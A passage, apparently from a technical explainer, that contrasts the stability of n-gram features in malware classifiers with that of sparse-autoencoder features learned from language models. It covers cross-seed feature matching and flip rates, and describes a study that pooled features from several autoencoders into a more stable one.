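| Where the list comes from | A selection rule applied before training | The autoencoder's training |
| How to find a feature in another run | Look for the same bytes | Look for a similar direction, which may not exist |
| How to find out what it means | Search the files and read the surroundings | Collect texts that activate it and test a description |
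| What retraining changes | The model being explained | The autoencoder, while the language model stays the same |
| What may recur when a single feature does not | A group of overlapping or co-occurring sequences | A subspace, or a combination of features |

Retraining can move the n-gram 008B4C240C89 from first place to fiftieth, but it is still the same six bytes, whereas a learned feature can disappear. A flip rate makes sense only for features that exist in both runs, so the number of top features that have a match should be measured first. Averaging attributions over seeds also requires matched features.

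The fourth row matters most for interpretation. If two malware classifiers rely on different n-grams, their feature rankings can differ and both be correct. But two autoencoders trained on the same language model describe the same computation, so any difference between them comes from the method of explanation. Using a single published autoencoder makes names and rankings easier to reproduce, but, like fixing SHAP's random seed, it doesn't show that another run would produce the same results.

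Groups are also harder to use with learned features. An analyst can add up the attributions of every n-gram that overlaps with "VirtualAlloc", but a subspace with hundreds of dimensions has no obvious name. As a more practical alternative, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, and its average detection score rose from 0.82 to 0.85. Some features became less stable during that training, which suggests that a few directions that vary between seeds are useful to the autoencoder.
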